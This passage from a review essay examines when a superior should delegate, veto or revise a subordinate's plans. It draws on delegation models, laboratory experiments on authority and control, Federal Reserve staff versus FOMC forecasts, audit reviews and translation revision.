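The conclusion depends on the kind of decision. When the superior can only accept or reject a project, *Accept or Reject* finds that an uninformed superior gets the same outcome from listening to advice as from delegating. In that case, a subordinate who recommends accepting does not reveal an exact figure that the superior could reduce.

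### Vetoes, caps and short menus

A superior can give up part of her right to revise instead of all of it. The following table compares several ways of doing this for the division head with a bias of 0.1.

| What the superior can do | Her average loss |
|---|---|
| Decide without asking him | 0.0833 |
| Hear his advice and grant any amount | 0.0308 |
| Accept his request or fall back on 0.5 | 0.0153 |
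| Hear his advice and grant 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.0113 |
| Grant whatever he asks for | 0.0100 |
| Grant whatever he asks for, up to 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| Accept his request or fall back on 0.9 | 0.0087 |

The political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel studied the closed rule described at the start, which is the legislative version of the first form of veto. According to *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004), they found that it can be better than the open rule, which lets the chamber rewrite a committee's bill. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan later corrected parts of their analysis but also concluded that a veto with a fixed fallback can outperform other rules.

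The budget example suggests why. Suppose the fallback is last year's budget of 0.5. If the division needs less than 0.4, its head asks for exactly what he wants, and his superior approves because the fallback would exceed the need by even more. He is less frank near the fallback. She would infer from a request for 0.6 that he needs only 0.5, and would veto it. In one stable pattern of behaviour, a division head who needs between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore settles for last year's budget, and one who needs between 0.6 and 0.8 asks for 0.9. He is frank again above 0.8. Her loss is about half what it would be if she could grant any amount, because he has less reason to disguise his needs at either end of the range. But the veto still leads him to exaggerate in the middle of the range, and she would do better to give it up.

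Dessein likewise found that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Mylovanov shows how much this depends on the fallback. In his version of the result, full delegation is better than a veto if the bias is at most a third of the distance between the fallback and the top of the range. With a bias of 0.1, delegation is better for any fallback up to 0.7. With a higher fallback, the veto is better unless the superior is very averse to risk.

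If she can choose the fallback, Mylovanov would have her set it at 0.9. When he asks for 0.6, she knows that he needs only 0.5, but rejecting the request would give him 0.9, so she approves it. He can therefore get exactly what he wants, up to 0.9, and any request above that gets 0.9. The veto works like a cap announced beforehand. The cap is better for her than full delegation because it removes his excess when the need is close to the maximum.

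If she also kept the right to grant 0.5, she would use it whenever he asked for slightly more, and he would stop making honest requests in that range. Mylovanov proves that to get the best results, she has to give up every option he might properly propose except the most extreme one. More freedom to correct individual budgets would leave both of them worse off on average.

Governments sometimes design a fallback. Mylovanov cites an American appropriations bill that provided 340 million dollars for an immigration technology programme but held back 160 million until congressional committees had approved a plan for spending it. If the committees rejected the plan, the programme would still have the other 180 million.

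A veto can't reproduce every useful set of limits. Mylovanov's general result requires, roughly, that the subordinate doesn't lean towards the middle, wanting too much when little is needed and too little when a lot is needed. With a subordinate who does, no single fallback keeps the superior from interfering in both cases. In Mylovanov's example of such a subordinate, though, the superior's best choice is full delegation anyway.

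Kolotilin and colleagues consider a superior who can rule out some decisions beforehand but can't promise how she will choose among the rest. In the budget example, her best menu has five amounts, spaced 0.2 apart. If the division head recommends 0.5, she infers that the need is between 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.4 on average. She would like to grant 0.4, but it isn't on the menu, and 0.3 and 0.5 are equally far from it. She gains nothing by changing his recommendation, so he can make it honestly. If the menu had steps of 0.1, she could cut each request by one step, and he would go back to exaggerating.

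They suggest that this may be why universities have up-or-out tenure rules. A department knows more than the university about a candidate but may be too generous. The university commits itself to either granting tenure or ending the appointment, so it can't offer a pay rise without tenure or postpone the decision. It can still reject the department's recommendation, but it has fewer ways to weaken it.

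In this example, the superior's loss is slightly larger with the short menu than with full delegation. With squared losses, though, the menu is better whenever the bias is above about 0.197. It is also better if her loss rises nearly in proportion to the error, because occasional large errors then matter less relative to the constant excess under delegation.

### When the right to intervene encourages effort

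In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior's knowledge makes her subordinate's work redundant. Orzach and Quist (2024) change this assumption in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*. Their subordinate searches for an idea, and his superior then investigates whether it would benefit either of them. Her work is useful only if he has found something, and his idea is worth more to him if she can stop it from becoming an embarrassing failure.

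An invented example shows how the prospect of revision can either encourage or discourage a subordinate from looking for ideas. Suppose that 60 per cent of his ideas would gain both him and his superior 10, 30 per cent would lose them both 10, and 10 per cent would gain him 10 but lose her 10. If she approves everything unseen, an idea is worth 4 to him on average. If she investigates every idea and rejects those that would hurt her, it is worth 6, so he has more reason to look for one. But if only 10 per cent of ideas are bad for both and 30 per cent are bad only for her, her scrutiny reduces the average value of an idea to him from 8 to 6. Her intervention motivates him when most of the ideas she rejects would have hurt him too, and discourages him when most would have benefited him.

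Handing him the decision could even backfire in the first case, because he needs her to investigate and she has less reason to if he can go ahead with ideas that hurt her. Orzach and Quist's example from business is Steve Jobs, who reportedly asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Apple's designers often described his interventions as motivating. This fits the model, since he paid close attention to the designs and usually kept their best features. But these designers worked at a very successful company, and we can't tell from their accounts how hard they would have worked if he had left them alone.

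A superior who keeps authority can also give her subordinate a reason to learn what she wants to know. Itoh and Morita (2023), in *Delegation and Decision Process in Organizations*, describe a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik in which a subordinate who can choose for himself suffers less from being poorly informed. He therefore investigates less, so the superior never delegates. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations*, study an adviser who chooses what to investigate before he gives advice. If he looks only into what interests him, his superior gives his advice less weight, and that can hurt him enough to make him investigate what interests her instead.

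The timing of the subordinate's work also matters. In *Delegation and incentives*, Bester and Krähmer (2008) find that delegation is less attractive when the subordinate works after the project is chosen and the superior has to motivate him to carry it out. In their model, delegation is never the best choice if he has limited liability, meaning that the superior can't make him pay when a project fails.

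The reasoning is easiest to follow with the subordinate's pay held fixed. A superior who keeps the choice of project can still pick the one he would have picked, and she will if his enthusiasm is worth more to her than the project's drawbacks. She can also pick another project when that would bring her more, even after allowing for the effort he will withhold, so she can't lose by keeping the choice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, he has already done his work when she decides, so she has no reason to consider the effort it took. A superior who rewrites a plan someone else must carry out at least has an incentive to ask how the change will affect that person's work.

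Even this result has exceptions. Itoh and Morita cite a 2002 model by Ján Zábojník in which a superior may delegate although she knows more than her subordinate, because it is cheaper to get him to work hard on a project he chose. In their own model, the subordinate gathers information before the project is chosen and carries the project out afterwards. He must decide whether the project is worth his effort, so he wants to know how likely it is to succeed. If the choice of project won't change, this information is worth four times as much to him when he values success twice as much. Letting him choose his favourite project can therefore make him both better informed and more willing to work. This combination can justify delegation, but the superior always keeps the choice if the subordinate doesn't control both the information and the execution.

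## Do experiments confirm that overruling weakens subordinates' work?

Laboratory experiments support the prediction that people work less when someone can overrule them, and the drop is often larger than theory implies. The evidence that they also become less honest is weaker. Experiments also suggest that superiors hold on to the right to decide even when it costs them money.

### A card game about authority

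In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a computer game. Their 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich. In each round, a principal and an agent had to pick one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's favourite and the rest paid nothing.

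The principal started each round with the right to choose the card but could give that right to the agent. Each player then privately chose an effort between 0 and 100, which was the percentage chance of seeing what every card paid. An effort of 50 cost 6.25 points and an effort of 100 cost 25. Finally, the player without the right to choose recommended a card, and the other player made the choice.

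Each player earned 40 points if their own favourite was chosen. The researchers set the points a player earned from the other's favourite at 35 where their interests were close and 20 where they were further apart. Players who had the right to decide and had seen the cards chose their own favourite at least 97 per cent of the time. A subordinate could therefore expect to be overruled whenever both players had seen the cards.

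In nearly all sessions, agents chose two effort levels, one for if they got the right to decide and one for if they didn't. The table therefore mostly compares the same people with and without that right.

| Payoff from the other player's favourite | Agents' effort with the right to decide | Agents' effort without it | Fall | Fall predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 for both | 59 | 27 | 32 | 10 |
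| 35 for the principal, 20 for the agent | 65 | 17 | 48 | 20 |
| 20 for the principal, 35 for the agent | 68 | 23 | 45 | 20 |
| 20 for both | 68 | 14 | 54 | 30 |

The fall in agents' effort was larger than predicted in every version, partly because agents with the right to decide worked harder than was profitable. Agents without that right made little effort, which was on average close to the most profitable amount given how hard they expected the principal to work. However, they tended to overestimate the principal's effort. When both players got 35 from the other's favourite, agents expected an effort of 59 from a principal who kept control, but the actual effort was 48.

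Individual agents differed widely. Depending on the version, agents without the right to decide put in no effort in 29 to 50 per cent of cases. This was almost never sensible. Raising effort from 0 to 5 cost about 0.06 points and, in the first version, was worth about 0.6 points to an agent who expected the principal to have a 59 per cent chance of seeing the cards. A smaller group consistently worked harder than was profitable, which kept the average up. The threat of being overruled seems to have discouraged a large minority far more than the model predicts, while others hardly reacted to it.

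### Keeping authority at a price

When the agent's favourite gave the principal 35 points, she had little to gain by overruling him. If both had seen the cards, her own favourite gave her only 5 points more. If neither had, she got 10 points instead of the 35 she would have got from an agent who had found his favourite. Theory predicted that principals would always delegate in these versions. They delegated only 36 per cent of the time when each player got 35 points from the other's favourite, and 43 per cent of the time when the agent got 20 from the principal's.

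In the first of these versions, principals who delegated earned 24.9 points on average and those who kept control earned 19.1. In the second, the figures were 26.6 and 18.4. Principals chose whether to delegate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Fehr and colleagues therefore also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to work. Based on their answers, delegating would have earned them more in 68 per cent of the cases where they kept control in the first version, and in 92 per cent in the second. Inexperience doesn't explain much of this reluctance to delegate. In a longer, 50-round experiment with a larger gain from delegating, principals still kept control 44 per cent of the time in the second half.

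One reason seems to be that people dislike being overruled. When a principal delegated and the agent picked the option the agent preferred, her payoff was the same whether or not she had seen the cards. Yet principals who had seen the cards and watched the agent choose differently were less likely to delegate in the next round. In a questionnaire describing the two situations, principals rated the one in which they knew what they were missing at 4.6 out of 7 and the other at 6.0.

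In another test, a principal who delegated couldn't look at the cards or make a recommendation, so she couldn't be overruled. Principals delegated 67 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent in a similar game where they could be overruled, even though they actually gained more by delegating in that game. Only 60 people played these two games, half of them as principals. The researchers think people avoid delegating because they expect to regret it. The same motive could explain why subordinates choose no effort, since someone who hasn't seen the cards can't know that a better one was passed over.

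A principal may also enjoy making the decision. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed a game to separate this enjoyment from her beliefs about the agent and her attitude to risk. Whoever has the right to decide chooses a project and an effort, which is the project's percentage chance of success. The principal also states the minimum effort the agent must make for her to let him decide. At exactly that effort, she should find keeping control and giving it up equally attractive.

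Suppose she would choose an effort of 50 herself and would delegate only to an agent whose effort was at least 40. With the payoffs in one of the games, keeping control gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points, after the cost of her effort. Delegating at that minimum gives her a 40 per cent chance of 190 and a 60 per cent chance of 100. Later, she sees these two gambles without being told where they came from and states the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of each. Suppose she asks for 140 points for the first and 160 for the second. Since she had treated the two options as equal when choosing whether to delegate, she was willing to give up 20 points to decide for herself.

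Bartling and colleagues found that Swiss participants placed substantial value on making decisions themselves. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan and got the same result. They also ran one version in which a computer program replaced the agent, and another in which the program decided on behalf of a person who had no say. People who only wanted power over others, or freedom from another person's choices, would have had no reason to pay for control when dealing only with a program. Only the wish to carry out one's own decision had a statistically significant effect in either country. Ferreira and colleagues note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that people did value independence from others. Neither team found that people valued power for its own sake.

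A superior who values decisions in this way isn't necessarily making a mistake when she overrules a good plan, because she gets something she wants. But her organisation may still be worse off. In the version of the card game where the agent got only 20 points from the principal's favourite, Fehr and colleagues estimate that keeping control reduced the pair's combined income by 30 per cent.

### Resentment of control

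Subordinates may also react to what control implies about them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave agents 120 points each and let them transfer some to a principal, who received double the amount. Before each agent chose, the principal could require a minimum transfer or leave the agent free. When the minimum was 10 points, agents who faced it transferred 17.5 on average, while those left free transferred 23.0. Purely selfish agents would have transferred nothing if left free, so requiring a minimum would always have helped the principal.

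Later work suggests that the effect is often weaker. For *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The original result appeared more clearly when people answered hypothetical questions about their motivation at work, or played without money at stake. Subordinates' statements about being controlled are therefore an unreliable guide to how much less they will do.

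A minimum transfer also differs from a revision because it restricts the agent before he acts and may signal distrust, whereas a principal who revises a plan may simply have learned something new. Fehr and colleagues point out that people in the experiments on control became less generous to a principal, while the subordinates in the card game gave up money of their own.

### Advisers who are more honest than theory predicts

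The card game mainly tested effort. An experiment on candour needs subordinates who already have the information and only have to decide whether to share it. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) describes one with 320 students in Hong Kong. A computer drew a number between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely. The decision-maker wanted to choose that number but couldn't see it. Advisers could see it, but they wanted the decision-maker to choose a number that was higher or lower by a fixed bias of 10 or 20.

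The researchers compared the open rule, under which the decision-maker could choose any number, with the closed rule. Both games had two advisers, one who wanted a higher number and one who wanted a lower one. Under the closed rule, the decision-maker had to accept the first adviser's proposal or fall back on 50, and the second adviser could only comment. The researchers also tested the open rule with a single adviser. That game, with a bias of 10, is the earlier example of the division head's budget on a scale of 0 to 100.

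The table gives the decision-maker's average squared error. The predictions for one adviser come from Crawford and Sobel's model, and those for two advisers come from Gilligan and Krehbiel's.

| Rule | Bias of 10: predicted | Bias of 10: observed | Bias of 20: predicted | Bias of 20: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, free choice | 308 | 134 | 608 | 383 |
| Two advisers, free choice | 53 | 94 | 427 | 307 |
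| Two advisers, proposal or 50 | 73 | 131 | 187 | 368 |

The single adviser was far more informative than theory predicts, as in earlier experiments of this kind. With a bias of 10, the decision-maker's loss was less than half the predicted amount. On paper, the decision-maker would still have lost less by delegating fully. If the adviser could choose any number up to 100 and always chose his favourite, the loss would have been about 93 points with a bias of 10 and 347 with a bias of 20. Keeping the right to revise added only about 40 points to the loss in each case, whereas theory predicts more than 200.

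The results for two advisers also complicate the case against revision. Gilligan and Krehbiel argued that restricting the decision-maker would encourage advisers to reveal more. Battaglini and colleagues split the loss into a part caused by the decision-maker's lack of information and a part caused by choices that are consistently too high or too low. With a bias of 10, the loss from lack of information was 93 under the open rule and 87 under the closed rule, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss from consistently high or low choices was 1 under the open rule and 44 under the closed rule, because the first adviser used his power to propose to push the result up by 6 or 7 points. The closed rule therefore kept the decision-maker from correcting this bias and provided little or no extra information.

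With a bias of 10, the open rule's overall advantage was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.057). With a bias of 20, the theory predicted a large advantage for the closed rule. The open rule did better instead, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The result also depends on what the second adviser can say. In the main experiment, he had to name a single number. When the researchers let him give a range under the closed rule, as in Gilligan and Krehbiel's original model, the loss from missing information fell to 47 with a bias of 10, significantly less than the 93 under the open rule. The total loss fell to 75, compared with 94 under the open rule, but that difference wasn't significant. A veto can therefore draw out more information than a right to revise if a second adviser has a good way to comment on the proposal.

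Decision-makers who were free to choose didn't always use advice well. In more than 95 per cent of cases under the open rule, one adviser named too high a number and the other named too low a number. With a bias of 20, decision-makers picked a number within half a point of 50 about 11 per cent of the time, though the true number fell in that range only 0.5 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that people who received conflicting advice often ignored all of it. In the main experiment, decisions weren't significantly better with two advisers than with one.

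These advisers were given their information, so the experiment couldn't detect any loss of effort. Together with the card game, it suggests that a right to revise does more harm when subordinates have to work for their information than when they already have it.

### Evidence from government offices

Field studies involve real work and larger consequences, but the best-known ones vary how much freedom officials have rather than whether a superior rewrites their plans. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, describes an experiment with 600 officials in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought everyday supplies for public offices. Government monitors normally had to approve their purchases before payment. The researchers arranged for a randomly chosen group to have more authority, including cash they could spend without prior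 approval and a limit on the paperwork that monitors could demand.

Officials given more autonomy paid about 9 per cent less, with no loss of quality in what they bought. The gain was larger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where monitors didn't delay approvals this way.

This is strong evidence that a right of approval can do harm, because the experiment assigned extra autonomy at random. But the monitors could delay or refuse a purchase and had little scope to replace it with a better one, so much of the benefit of autonomy probably came from avoiding delay. A superior who revised orders quickly, using information about prices elsewhere, might have had a very different effect.

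Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied a wider range of work in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), combining a survey of management in the Nigerian civil service with engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects. An increase of one standard deviation in officials' autonomy was associated with an 18 per cent higher completion rate, and the same increase in incentives and monitoring with a 14 per cent lower rate.

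Nobody assigned these management practices at random, so an organisation may give more freedom to officials who are already good at finishing projects, or monitor those who aren't. The researchers allowed for many differences between projects and organisations, but can't rule this out completely. The survey's measure of autonomy also covers much more than whether superiors change a plan. The Nigerian results fit the card game's finding that authority motivates people, but they don't show that revision discouraged the officials who had less authority.

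### Why superiors may revise too much

A superior who understood all this might still make too many changes, because people tend to give advice too little weight compared with their own opinion. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found this in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), where participants made an estimate, saw someone else's and could then change their answer. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but not for the adviser's.

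In the earlier example, the superior's squared error was four times her subordinate's, so by the weighting formula she should give her own estimate only 20 per cent of the weight. If she gives it 70 per cent, the squared error of the final figure is 0.3² + 4 × 0.7², or 2.05, about twice what it would have been if she had approved his plan unchanged. A superior who reads the plan before she forms a view may be less prone to give her own estimate too much weight, because the draft then influences that estimate.

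People also think better of work they have helped produce. In *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias* (1998), Jeffrey Pfeffer, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that participants rated the same draft advertisement more highly if they believed they had supervised its production. A superior with this bias will tend to see her revisions as improvements, so her impression of the final plan is poor evidence that she was right to change it.

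The fear of being a rubber stamp could have a similar effect. If a superior approves ten good plans unchanged, her employer may be unable to tell whether she read them carefully, while a page of corrections at least looks like work. These experiments don't test that motive directly, but principals who kept control in the card game worked harder than was profitable, even though nobody was judging their diligence. In the version where both players got 35 points from the other's favourite, their average effort was 48, when 42 would have earned them the most given what they expected of the agent. The extra effort also made them more likely to see the cards and overrule him.

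## Do superiors improve the forecasts, audits and texts they revise?

Researchers can test revision outside the laboratory when they can score the subordinate's and superior's versions against the same standard. They have done this for economic forecasts, audit files containing known errors, and translations, with mixed results. Superiors improve a draft most when they can check it against a separate source, such as an invoice or the original of a translated text.

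### Two forecasts of the same economy

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, produces two sets of forecasts for the economy. About a week before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, the bank's staff send the committee's members a forecast. Twice a year the members also submit their own forecasts for inflation, unemployment and economic growth. They have already seen the staff's figures, and they can still change their own for about a week after the meeting. The bank reports the committee's forecasts to Congress and keeps the staff's forecasts secret for five years.

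This arrangement avoids two of the problems described at the start. The staff's version is preserved, so researchers can score both versions against what happened. The committee also issues its forecasts on a fixed timetable, so it can't pick only the cases where it expects to do well.

Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, compared the committee's forecasts with the staff's from 1979 to 2001. They took the middle of the members' figures, after dropping the extremes, as the committee's forecast. The committee had clear advantages, since it could use up to two weeks of additional data, its members were freer than the staff to choose their assumptions about future interest rates, and they could always have copied the staff's numbers.

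Romer and Romer fitted this equation to the past forecasts:

outcome = *a* + *b* × staff forecast + *c* × committee forecast + error

The weights *b* and *c* are the ones that would have predicted the outcomes best. For inflation, *a* was −0.20, *b* was 1.10 and *c* was −0.10. If the staff and the committee both forecast inflation of 3 per cent, the equation predicts 2.8 per cent. Raising the committee's forecast to 3.5 per cent lowers the prediction to 2.75 per cent. So when the committee raised the staff's figure, inflation didn't turn out any higher on average.

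When *b* and *c* add up to about one, *c* corresponds to *w* in the earlier weighting formula and measures the share of the committee's change that was worth making.

| Forecast | Best weight on staff | Best weight on committee | Staff's mean squared error | Committee's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
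| Growth | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 1.99 |

The committee's changes increased the squared error of the inflation forecasts by a quarter. Its forecasts of unemployment and growth were about as accurate as the staff's, and the small differences could be due to chance. The staff overestimated inflation by 0.25 percentage points on average and the committee by 0.38. Once these averages are squared, the committee's larger bias accounts for nearly half of its extra error. The committee could have removed that part by correcting for its past overestimates.

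The committee's weight for inflation has a standard error of 0.37, so it could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.6. Romer and Romer's second calculation, which relies less on the kinds of forecast that tend to have larger errors, put the weight at −0.38, with an upper limit of about 0.1, so the finding for inflation is fairly solid. For unemployment, neither calculation can rule out that half of each change was worth making.

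The committee also seems to have improved. The best weight on its growth forecast was −0.03 before 1991 and 1.74 from 1991 on. A weight above 1 means that members were right to move away from the staff's forecast and should have moved further. The best weight on its unemployment forecast rose from −0.66 to 0.35, though neither figure differs reliably from zero.

### When the committee acts on its own forecast

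Unlike most sales forecasts, a central bank's forecast can change the outcome. If the committee fears inflation and raises interest rates, inflation may fall and make a sound forecast look wrong. Romer and Romer's results suggest that this didn't distort the comparison much. When the committee's inflation forecast was one percentage point above the staff's, the committee tended to set the interest rate about 0.3 points higher than usual for the staff's forecast. The typical gap between the two forecasts was only about 0.3 points, so the usual effect on interest rates would have been about a tenth of a point.

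Romer and Romer were more worried that the committee had made mistakes by acting on poor forecasts. They read the transcripts of three meetings where the two forecasts were unusually far apart. In July 1979, several members expected more inflation than the staff did, and this was one reason why the committee kept policy tight despite high unemployment. Inflation turned out closer to the staff's forecast. In February 1991, members thought the staff too optimistic about growth and too pessimistic about inflation. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, said he had been looking at the prices inside many companies and talking to a lot of people. He concluded that interest rates might have to come down further. This time inflation turned out closer to the committee's forecast. (At the third meeting, in 1982, concern about the money supply seems to have mattered more than the forecasts.)

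Two meetings are too few to establish a rule, but Greenspan cited evidence of his own. In the 1979 remarks that Romer and Romer quote, members mostly said only that they felt gloomier than the staff.

### Was the comparison fair?

Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, objected that an ordinary regression can misjudge how much the committee members' knowledge is worth, because their published forecast combines that knowledge with some noise. One of their remedies was to replace the committee's forecast with the part that could be predicted from earlier forecasts, recent economic data and the staff's current forecast. The staff still did better on inflation, with a weight of 1.89 against the committee's −0.88. Another remedy gave weights of 4.77 and −3.64, but with standard errors above 2. For unemployment and growth, neither remedy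 showed which forecast deserved more weight.

It is hard to tell which set of forecasts is better because they are so similar, with correlations of 0.99 for inflation and unemployment and 0.97 for growth. However, the committee's inflation forecasts were significantly less accurate. Franses and colleagues concluded that the forecasts were "equally good or equally bad", which seems right for unemployment and growth but is too generous to the committee on inflation.

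They also found that the committee consistently used information that wasn't in the staff's current forecast, and concluded from this that the committee has real expertise. But the committee could have used that information consistently and still made the forecast worse.

A more radical defence is that the committee was forecasting a bad outcome it wanted to guard against, rather than the most likely one. Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, suggest that members don't fully trust the staff's model of the economy, so they consider what could go badly if the model is wrong and choose an interest rate that would work tolerably well even then. If they publish this worst case as their forecast, it will be less accurate than the staff's whenever the staff's model is right. It will also help predict interest rates, as Romer and Romer found, because the committee sets rates with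 the worst case in mind.

The committee expected lower unemployment than the staff did, which does not seem like a worst case. Ellison and Sargent answer that high inflation combined with low unemployment can signal lasting trouble. In their model, plausible assumptions produce a worst case with this combination. The model shows that their explanation can fit the numbers, but not that members were thinking this way. The bank also presents the forecasts to Congress as its view of how the economy is likely to develop.

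Nunes offers a simpler account in *Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?* He compared the committee's forecasts with those of the White House and private economists, which were both finished before the staff's. The committee typically moved about a quarter of the way from the staff's forecast towards the White House's for inflation, and about two-fifths of the way for unemployment. To be as accurate as possible, it should have given the White House's inflation forecast no weight. Private economists forecast growth well enough to deserve more weight than the committee gave them, but this was the only one of six cases in which an outside forecast did.

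Nunes doesn't claim that members copied these forecasts, since they may have held similar opinions. He points out that Congress designed the committee to represent varied views. Forecasting specialists also often recommend giving rival forecasts equal weight, because the best forecaster of the past decade may not be the best in the next. The committee's weights lay mostly between equal weights and those that past accuracy would justify. His results fit poorly with the worst-case explanation, because the committee leaned towards private economists' forecasts too, and those economists don't set interest rates and have no reason to publish worst cases.

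### Later forecasts and bad times

Using more recent data, Binder and Wetzel (2018) found in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* that policymakers had begun to improve on the staff's forecasts, and that they added more when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. Research with the same finding, quoted on the blog Unassuming Economist (2018), suggests why. Judgment can introduce psychological biases, but it can also make up for the limits of a formal model, especially when events have no close precedent.

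The improvement is probably small on average. Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* compared 142 pairs of forecasts made by the Fed's staff and its policy committee between 2007 and 2017, and found the two groups almost equally accurate. Their errors were also highly correlated, so the same events surprised both groups. The committee predicted higher overall inflation than the staff in 75 per cent of cases and lower inflation in only 1 per cent. This sometimes helped, as in December 2015, when the staff expected prices to rise by 1.2 per cent over the following year, the committee expected 1.6 per cent, and the actual figure was 1.7 per cent.

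The committee can still have contributed something even though the two sets of forecasts were equally accurate. By the earlier weighting formula, if two forecasts have the same squared error, the best forecast lies halfway between them, so half of each change was worth making. But with a typical gap of 0.2 percentage points, going halfway would reduce the squared error by only about 0.01. The committee's changes could also have produced larger gains in a crisis and slight harm in calmer years, which would give the same average.

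Committee members may contribute more through their discussions than through their numerical forecasts. Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, used software to analyse the language of 77 meeting transcripts and the accompanying staff reports, and tested whether it helped to predict the whole range of possible outcomes, including unusually bad or good ones. The committee's discussions of risk added information about extreme outcomes, especially for growth and unemployment. A member who warns that the banks look fragile may help the staff even if she can't say how much to lower the growth forecast.

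Romer and Romer proposed that the committee should accept the staff's forecasts and only choose the policy. The later evidence suggests that this is too strict, at least in a crisis, but it supports a weaker rule that members should give a reason, and preferably new evidence, when they depart from the staff's figures.

### Reviewing an audit

When an audit firm checks a company's accounts, junior staff test samples of transactions and record what they find in working papers. A senior reviews these papers, a manager reviews the senior's work, and a partner signs the final opinion. Each reviewer can demand more testing or change the conclusion.

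In *The Effect of the Review Process on Auditor Judgments* (1985), Ken Trotman and Philip Yetton asked auditors to rate a company's internal controls, the routines that prevent errors and fraud. A manager's review made seniors' ratings more consistent with each other, but so did having two seniors discuss the case or averaging two seniors' separate ratings. The researchers found no significant difference between the three methods.

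By the weighting formula, averaging the ratings of two equally accurate seniors halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, and cuts it by a quarter if the correlation is 0.5. A manager may be more accurate than either senior, but she sees the senior's rating before forming her own, which tends to pull hers towards it. A second senior who rates the work without seeing the first rating avoids this influence, and his time costs less than the manager's.

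Consistent judgments can still be inaccurate, and averaging doesn't remove mistakes that both auditors learned in training. Averaging also works better for ratings than for specific errors. If one auditor notices that somebody has entered an invoice twice, the firm should remove the second entry. Averaging his figure with that of a colleague who missed it would correct only half the error.

Researchers test reviewers by planting errors in working papers and counting how many they find. In *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (1994), Robert Ramsay distinguished mechanical errors, such as a figure copied wrongly from another page, from conceptual errors, such as a test that can't support the conclusion drawn from it. Managers were better at finding conceptual errors, while seniors did relatively better on mechanical ones. A manager's higher rank therefore doesn't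 make a senior's review unnecessary. Managers may have lost the habit of checking each figure, and seniors may lack the experience to see that the firm ran the wrong test.

Reviewers of any rank also have the advantage of not having made the original judgment. Robert Libby and Ken Trotman found in *The Review Process as a Control for Differential Recall of Evidence in Auditor Judgments* (1993) that people who had reached a conclusion tended to remember the evidence that supported it, while reviewers remembered more of the evidence against it.

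Experiments with planted errors probably overstate how much reviewers help. Participants can guess that the papers they review contain mistakes, and the papers usually contain more of them than a competent firm's files would. By the earlier calculation, a reviewer is most likely to do net good when drafts are often wrong. These experiments also provide more evidence on how many errors reviewers find than on how many correct entries they spoil.

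The prospect of review also affects auditors' work, and can improve it. In *Electronic versus Face-to-Face Review* (2004), Joseph Brazel, Christopher Agoglia and Richard Hatfield compared auditors who expected to discuss their papers with the reviewer in person and auditors who expected comments by computer. Those who expected a meeting made better judgments and relied less on the previous year's papers, but took longer. An auditor who has to defend his reasoning in person can expect his effort to count, unlike the subordinates in the card game described in the previous section, who slackened because a superior's choice could make their effort worthless.

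### Translations checked with and without the original

Translation is an unusually clean test of how well people revise work they can only partly check. A second translator, called a reviser, often corrects a translation before the client receives it. She can compare it with the original sentence by sentence, or read the translation alone. Reading it alone is quicker and lets her check grammar and style, but not whether the translation is faithful.

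Suppose a French report contains the words "emploie actuellement 200 personnes" ("currently employs 200 people"). The translator mistakes *actuellement* for "actually" and writes, "The company actually employs 200 people." This is correct English and makes sense, so a reviser who hasn't seen the French has no reason to change it.

She may also introduce errors of her own. If a translation of some minutes reads, "The committee took note of the report", she might think this clumsy and change "took note of" to "welcomed". But diplomats use "took note" to avoid expressing approval.

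In *The GREVIS Project* (2005), Louise Brunette, Chantal Gagnon and Jonathan Hine compared professional revisers' work with and without the original text. Those who consulted the original produced texts that were more accurate, more readable and better suited to their audience. Knowing what a sentence is supposed to mean also seems to help a reviser write it well. The researchers considered revision without the original less useful than no revision at all.

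Isabelle Robert and Luuk Van Waes ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Selecting a Translation Revision Procedure* (2014). Sixteen professionals each revised four similar translations, using a different method for each, while software recorded their keystrokes. The revisers read one translation without the original and compared another with the original. They did both for the remaining two, reading first for one and comparing first for the other. Reading without the original gave significantly worse results than comparing. Doing both took longer than comparing alone but didn't significantly improve the result. This suggests that revisers benefit from checking the original rather than from reading the translation more times.

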